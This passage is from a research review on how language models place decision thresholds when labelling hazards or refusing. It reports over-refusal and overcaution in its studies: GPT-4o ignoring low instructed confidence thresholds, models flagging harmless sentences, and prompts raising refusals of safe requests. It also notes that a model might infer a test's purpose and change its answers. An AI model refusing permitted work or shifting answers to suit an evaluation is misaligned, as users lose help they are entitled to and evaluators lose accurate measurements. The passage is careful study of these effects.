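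These experiments make it harder to say what "the model's threshold" refers to. Suppose a model always applies a cutoff of 20%, but its risk estimate for one patient averages 15% and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. It will screen that patient in about 31% of runs.

In his blog post *do llms have beliefs*, Wilder asks whether a belief belongs to the trained model, the model with a particular system prompt, or the model with a whole conversation behind it. The branching results suggest that an estimate belongs partly to the individual conversation, but they provide less evidence about the cutoff. In the larger run, Smolin and Wilder kept the cutoffs from their original fit and let only the belief change with the reasoning, which was enough to improve the predictions. This is compatible with a stable cutoff and a shifting estimate, but they did not fit a separate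 cutoff to each piece of reasoning.

If an experimenter generated a model's reasoning once and resampled only the final answer, the model's flip point would look more stable than it is.

### Imposing a threshold on a model's own confidence

A model can apply a threshold to its confidence in its own answers as well as to claims about the world, such as those about kidney disease and werewolves. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* with 1,000 factual questions. GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B first chose one of four possible answers to each question. The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen answer, rescaled to match how often the model was right on a separate set of questions.

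The researchers then gave the models the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. One version of the prompt named no threshold, while another told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. They used logistic curves to find the point at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain.

| Model | Confidence at that point, no threshold in the prompt | Instructed threshold at that point, when 80% confident |
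|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 46% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 74.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen 80B | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.4% | 53.5% |

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have 80% in the last column. When GPT-4o is 80% confident, it abstains half the time even if the prompt tells it to answer at anything above 46%. Its fitted rule is

instructed threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

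with both in percent. Turned around, this gives a cutoff of about 60% when the prompt states 10%, and 82% when it states 50%. A 40-point rise in the instruction therefore raises the cutoff by only 22 points. Even at a stated threshold of 10%, as Moon notes, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions.

DeepSeek's nearly perfect figure in the table depends on how hard the question is. By the fitted coefficients, its indifference threshold is about 32 points higher for the easiest questions than for the hardest at the same confidence. The models also shifted gradually from answering to abstaining. On GPT-4o's curve, the threshold would have to rise by 136 points at a fixed confidence for abstention to go from 10% to 90%, which is more than the whole scale. The indifference points describe a tendency across many questions and poorly predict what a model will do on any one of them.

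The cutoffs in the middle column aren't quite defaults, either. That prompt warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and added that "It's better to be safe than sorry." A neutral prompt might have produced lower cutoffs. According to the rule fitted to GPT-4o, telling it to use a threshold of about 41% would also produce its 77% cutoff.

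Gemma's results depended even more directly on wording. Under the prompt that worked for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's figure of 53.5% therefore applies to that paraphrase, and the original prompt would have given a very different figure even though it stated the same rule.

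The researchers also tried to change Gemma's confidence directly by adding a signal to its internal activations. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7% at the strongest high-confidence one. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This split is less informative than it appears because their measure of the confidence shift includes the probability of the abstention option, and Gemma abstains when that option is the most probable. The signal may therefore have changed Gemma's readiness to abstain as much as its confidence.

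One of Kumaran and colleagues' findings seems to conflict with the idea of a single hidden belief. They asked each model to rate its confidence in words, and also measured its confidence from token probabilities. Each measure helped to predict abstention even after accounting for the other. They infer that the models draw on a richer internal state than either measure captures. But two noisy measurements of one belief could produce the same pattern, because each would correct some of the other's errors. Smolin and Wilder found no benefit from a second hidden number, but all 16 of their answers were written text, so they couldn't have detected a difference between what a model writes and its token probabilities.

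In both studies, a model's estimate predicted its decisions even when its cutoff was in the wrong place. The studies differ in how closely the best cutoffs followed the instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra is much newer than GPT-4o and could reason before deciding, while Kumaran and colleagues' models had to answer with a single number and no written reasoning. Running Terra with and without reasoning would show how much of its consistency depends on being able to work out the threshold first.

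## The same scenario under different instructions and in different company

A model's answer can change even when the scenario and the question stay the same. The company behind a chatbot usually gives it a system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. The model also reads the earlier questions and answers before it answers the next question. And a scenario can include a further fact, such as who is involved, that doesn't change the main danger.

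A model can change its answer without changing its cutoff. If a user mentions that most mushrooms in a wood are poisonous, the model should be more likely to call an unfamiliar one unsafe, because its estimate of the risk has gone up.

### System prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested how much system prompts change a model's readiness to refuse requests. They wrote eight families of prompts, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking about unclear ones or offering a safe alternative. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three versions at each level, for a total of 72 prompts. In the refusal family, a vague prompt reads "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit one describes which requests to refuse, and a prompt with a fallback adds what to do in other or doubtful cases. Ten open models responded to 850 requests under every prompt,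 600 unsafe and 250 safe, and three commercial models responded to a much smaller set.

A lower criterion c means more refusals here. The average c was 0.553 under the prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 under those that favoured refusing, and all 13 models moved in that direction. For a model with a d' of 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also lowered c, with almost no effect on d':

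| Clarity of the prompt | c | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.506 | 2.36 |
| Explicit | 0.435 | 2.35 |
| Explicit with fallback | 0.363 | 2.41 |

Gupta and Tanwisuth compared the size of these effects using partial eta squared, the share of the variation in a measure that one factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. For prompt family, it was 0.286 for the criterion and 0.080 for sensitivity. For clarity, the values were 0.188 and 0.014.

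The choice of model mattered far more than either, at 0.942 for the criterion and 0.914 for sensitivity. System prompts therefore shifted each model's readiness to refuse without erasing the differences between models. Part of the model effect may come from differences in which requests the models received, since GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 each. When the researchers restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests, prompt family still affected the criterion (0.215) more than sensitivity (0.060). But only eight of those requests were unsafe, so one changed answer moves a model's hit rate under a given prompt by 12.5 percentage points.

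The clarity effect may just come from an extra instruction to refuse. Many of the fallback prompts, including some in the answering family, tell the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, and the vague versions don't mention this.

A model can recognise a dangerous request and respond with a safe alternative or a question instead of refusing. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted both as non-refusals, so a refusal is not equivalent to the label "unsafe". Prompts that favoured clarification raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%, so some of the change in c and d' may reflect the form of cautious answers. The classification of responses, which the researchers did with language models, was also imperfect. A human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 responses, and most disagreements were about safe alternatives.

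The study is good evidence that instructions can change how a model responds to a danger, but weaker evidence that they change what it calls dangerous. An experimenter could test for the second effect by putting the same system prompts before the question about cooked rice. If "Be safety-first" moved the flip point from 4.3 hours to 3 but left the elicited probability of illness unchanged, the prompt would probably have lowered the model's cutoff.

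### A stated base rate

A prompt can also include an estimate of how common the danger is. *Represented but misread* describes a test of this in which small open models judged whether German texts were written by a person or a machine. A sentence in the prompt gave the share of machine-written texts in the study as about 20%, 50% or 80%.

Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "machine" in 48 of 72 comparisons, which covered different models, training stages, text collections and answer orders. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both shares, so the criterion couldn't move. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

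These shifts don't show that the models changed the probability they required before answering "machine", because a judge with a fixed probability cutoff has to move its criterion when the base rate changes. If its criterion stayed the same, its probability cutoff would have changed. The odds that a text exactly at c is machine-written are again the odds in the whole set times e^(d'c). Raising the base rate from 20% to 80% raises those odds in the whole set from 1/4 to 4, a factor of 16. To keep the odds at c the same, the judge must lower c by ln(16)/d', or 2.77/d'. With a d' of 2 and a cutoff of 50%, c should fall from +0.69 to −0.69.

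The models did not make this adjustment accurately. An ideal judge would multiply the odds of "machine" by 16 for every text. Before post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, the six models multiplied them by between 1.2 and 4. After post-training, five of the six multiplied them by between 39 and about 56,000. Part of that jump occurred because the post-trained models tend to give more extreme probabilities in general. The factor also depended on the wording, and for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B it fell from about 42,000 to 270 when the sentence gave the human share first.

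The same calculation applies to "safe" and "unsafe", although the task has nothing to do with danger and the models often could hardly tell the two kinds of text apart. A model told that 80% of the frozen lakes in a test are dangerous should switch between "safe" and "unsafe" at thicker ice than one told 20%, even if both tolerate the same risk. If the prompt doesn't give the share of dangerous lakes, the model may assume one, and a phrase such as "hazard recognition test" could suggest that hazards are common.

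### One sentence or a list of them

Showing a model many items at once also gives it information about how common the danger is. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) compared how three small models judged toxic, offensive and hateful sentences individually and in long lists where 5% to 50% of the sentences were harmful.

When given sentences one at a time, the models flagged too many. In a set with equal numbers of hateful and other sentences, Llama 3 8B flagged 92% of the hateful ones but also 60% of the others. When given sentences in a list, it flagged a smaller share of the harmful ones, and the total share it flagged came closer to the share that was actually harmful. It also caught a larger share of the harmful sentences when they made up more of the list. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list may help the model estimate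 how many sentences are harmful without helping it identify which ones.

This is closer to a "safe" or "unsafe" label than a refusal is, but the two tests required different kinds of answers. The models answered yes or no about a single sentence, but for a list they returned the numbers of the harmful sentences, so a sentence they overlooked looked the same as one they classified as harmless. Overlooking probably explains part of the difference, because the models missed more harmful sentences in longer lists and generally did best on those near the beginning. A cleaner test would end both prompts with the same yes-or-no question about one sentence and change only the sentences before it.

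### When danger becomes rare

People's categories can also change with the mix of cases they see. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants. By the end, those participants were calling dots blue that they had earlier said were not.

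The effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent and paid them for consistency. It reversed when blue dots became more common. It also appeared when people judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening, and when they reviewed 240 research proposals in the role of an ethics board. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

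Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss one explanation, range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the most extreme items they have seen and partly by its rank among all the items they have seen. Suppose a borderline face is more threatening than five of the last ten faces. If most of the threatening faces disappear, the same face may be more threatening than nine of the last ten, and so seem more threatening than before.

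Rarity can also have the opposite effect. People searching for something, such as an object in a picture, usually miss a target more often when targets are rare, because they require more evidence before reporting one (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021). *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that the direction can depend on feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions. When they learned after each picture whether they had been right, a low rate of disease made them more reluctant to report it. Without feedback, they seemed slightly less reluctant, but the difference could have been due to chance. The reluctance acquired with feedback also carried over into the next block of pictures.

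No published study appears to have repeated the experiment by Levari and colleagues with a language model. In the nearest test, Albrecht and Spektor trained a tiny neural network with a short-term memory to sort numbers into two categories, and made one category rare halfway through the training data. On a test with the same imbalance, the network recognised all of the common category but only 61% of the rare one, the opposite of what people did with the dots. But they gave the network the right answers during training, so the fairer comparison may be with people who get feedback, who also tend to miss rare cases.

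Llama 3 caught fewer harmful sentences in a list when they were rare, which is consistent with the network's results. But we can't tell from either result what a large model would do after a long run of harmless questions. An experimenter could test this by putting the same borderline scenario after 20 answered questions, of which either two or ten involved real danger. Asking for the label in one copy of the conversation and the probability of harm in another would help show whether the share of dangerous questions had changed the model's cutoff or its estimate.

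### A rising series in one conversation

It would be cheaper to run the rice experiment in a single conversation, asking about one hour, then two, then three and so on, but earlier answers could affect later ones.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that earlier turns in a conversation affect a model's later answers. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) asked models related yes-or-no questions about 120 subjects, such as whether chess is a sport, and found that changing a single token, the model's earlier answer, affected its answers to later, different questions. *AMEL* (2026) reports that the general tone of earlier messages also shifts a model's judgments, mostly on ambiguous items. Items near a flip point are ambiguous by definition, so showing a series in one conversation is most likely to distort the answers the experimenter needs to locate that point.

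Suppose the invented model from the rice experiment tends to repeat its recent answers. A run of "safe" answers lowers its log-odds of answering "unsafe" by 1.5, and a run of "unsafe" answers raises them by the same amount. With the slope of 2.69 from that experiment, these shifts move the flip point by 0.56 doublings in either direction.

| How the experimenter asks | Flip point |
|---|---|
| Separate conversations | 4.3 hours |
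| Rising series, after a run of "safe" answers | 6.4 hours |
| Falling series, after a run of "unsafe" answers | 2.9 hours |

A model that reacted against its earlier answers would show the reverse, flipping early in the rising series and late in the falling series. *AMEL* found both patterns, with models moving towards the tone of the conversation on items where it matched the right answer and away from it on items where it didn't. A borderline scenario has no clear right answer, so the direction is hard to predict.

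A single conversation can even create a flip point where none exists. Imagine a model that ignores the number of hours. It first answers "safe", then has a 15% chance of switching to "unsafe" at each later question, and never switches back. These are the shares of "unsafe" answers it would give over many rising series:

| 1 h | 2 h | 3 h | 4 h | 6 h | 8 h | 12 h | 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
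| 0% | 15% | 28% | 39% | 48% | 56% | 62% | 68% |

These numbers seem to show a flip point between 6 and 8 hours. Each conversation would look even more convincing, because it would contain at most one switch. Running the series in both directions would reveal the problem, because in a falling series the same model would call one-hour-old rice unsafe more often than day-old rice.

A rising series may also reveal the purpose of the test. After questions about one, two, three and four hours, a model could infer that the experimenter expects the answer to change at some point, and change it for that reason.

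Separate conversations prevent all of this, because the model never sees its other answers. The order of the queries then hardly matters, although a random order still protects the results if a commercial model is updated halfway through the experiment. If the questions must share a conversation, a random order keeps the earlier answers from always biasing the response at a given level in the same direction. The earlier answers still have an influence, so the fitted curve will usually be flatter, and the flip point can shift if most of the scenarios are dangerous or most are harmless.

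The drawback of separate conversations is that people often ask about safety in the middle of a longer exchange. A flip point of 4.3 hours measured in an empty conversation may not apply after a user has spent half an hour asking about food poisoning.

### Two variables give a boundary, not a point

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, on scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime and must decide whether to report it. The crimes had four levels of severity, which for assault ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that broke bones. The offender's relationship to the witness also varied, from stranger to family member. The models answered three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would.

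For all three questions, the models answered "yes" more often as the crime became more serious and less often as the offender became closer to the witness. But only the predictions about people varied much, averaging around 50% "yes". The other two questions averaged above 90%, so the models would report nearly everything, and the series contains little evidence of where their own decisions would switch to "no".

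The models' predictions of human behaviour may be fairly realistic, but they are not evidence of a model's own cutoff. They ranked 80 scenarios much as four human annotators did. The comparison is loose because the annotators judged whether each case should be reported, while the models predicted whether people would report it.

The design still shows why a flip point can depend on a second fact. Number the levels of severity s and closeness r from 1 to 4, and suppose that the log-odds of reporting are 2s − r − 2. This invented model would report the following shares of cases:

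| Severity | Stranger | Acquaintance | Friend | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 27% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| Moderate | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Major | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Critical | 99% | 98% | 95% | 88% |

The model flips at moderate severity for an acquaintance and at major severity for a relative. Its flip points lie on the line s = (r + 2)/2. Averaging over the four relationships would put the flip between moderate and major, which is right only for friends. If the prompt didn't mention the relationship, the result would depend on which one the model assumed.

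Labels of "safe" and "unsafe" often need this kind of boundary too. The American rule for cooked food has one, since its time limit halves above 32 °C. A model that copied this pattern might switch from "safe" to "unsafe" at 4.3 hours in a 21 °C kitchen and at 2.2 hours in a 32 °C one. Both switch points could come from the same cutoff on the risk of illness, because bacteria grow faster in the warmer kitchen.

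A witness's closeness to an offender doesn't change how much damage a punch does, but reporting a brother may be worse for the witness than reporting a stranger. In the break-even formula, closeness therefore changes the losses from the two answers, whereas warmth changes the probability of harm. Some facts change both. A child on a frozen lake is lighter than an adult and so less likely to break the ice, but people may also accept less risk on a child's behalf. Asking the model separately for the probability of harm to the child and to the adult would help show how much of the difference in flip points came from its probability estimates.

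Mapping a boundary across two variables takes more queries than finding a threshold on one. Testing eight durations at four temperatures gives 32 combinations, or 640 queries at 20 per combination. Fitting a logistic curve with both variables takes fewer queries because it pools the answers from all the combinations, but it assumes that the boundary is a straight line on the chosen scales. It would therefore miss the pattern if a model's answers didn't depend on temperature until the kitchen reached 30 °C.

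### Steering a model with fear

Of these experiments, only *FearCaut-Qwen* measured hazard labels directly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B labelled 65 buildings Green, Yellow or Red (unsafe to enter) from photographs taken after earthquakes. Normally it missed most of the 37 unsafe buildings but never labelled any of the other 28 Red.

The researcher tried to make the model more cautious with a signal associated with fear. The signal was the average difference between the model's internal activations for frightening photographs and for neutral ones. To keep it from simply representing damaged buildings, the researcher first removed photographs of rubble, earthquakes and other disasters. Adding half of this difference to the model's activations changed its labels dramatically:

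| Signal | Unsafe buildings labelled Red | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | – | – |
| Fear added | 75.7% | −1.52 | −0.49 |
| Fear subtracted | 0% | +0.81 | −1.63 |
| Random signal of the same size | 32.4% | −0.45 | −0.60 |

With the fear signal, the model also labelled 10 of the other 28 buildings Red. It had become more likely to label buildings Red but no better at recognising unsafe ones. The fall in d' is less certain than the fall in c because the model originally raised no false alarms, so its starting d' depends on the log-linear correction.

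A matching signal for happiness had almost no effect. The researcher could not test sadness this way, because the sadness signal left the model unable to sort emotions properly at every strength tried. The fear signal's effect may therefore come from unpleasant emotions in general rather than fear in particular. The experiment shows that activations associated with frightening pictures influenced the model's labels, but not that the model felt afraid.

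Fear seems to have acted mainly by changing how the model described the photographs, not by lowering its cutoff. The model first writes a description of the photographs, then chooses a label using that description, similar past cases and a set of inspection rules. Adding the fear signal only during the description produced 94% of the effect, while adding it only during the choice of label, with the description unchanged, produced 6%.

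The signal therefore mainly changed the evidence that reached the final judgment. The signal detection formulas can't distinguish this from a lower criterion, because adding the same amount of evidence of danger to every building raises hits and false alarms just as lowering the criterion does. As with a stated base rate, the criterion c can change a lot while the level of risk the model accepts stays the same.

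It is unclear what changed in the descriptions. The average severity ratings in them were higher when the researcher added the fear signal, but also when the researcher subtracted it, even though the Red labels then disappeared. Steering did work better than moving the threshold on the model's probabilities. When the researcher lowered that threshold until the unsteered model also gave 38 Red labels, its d' was 0.53, compared with 1.03 for the steered model.

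These results come from one small model and 65 buildings. The researcher also added the signal directly to the model's activations, which an ordinary user can't do, so we don't yet know whether a frightening story earlier in a conversation would shift a model's labels in the same way.
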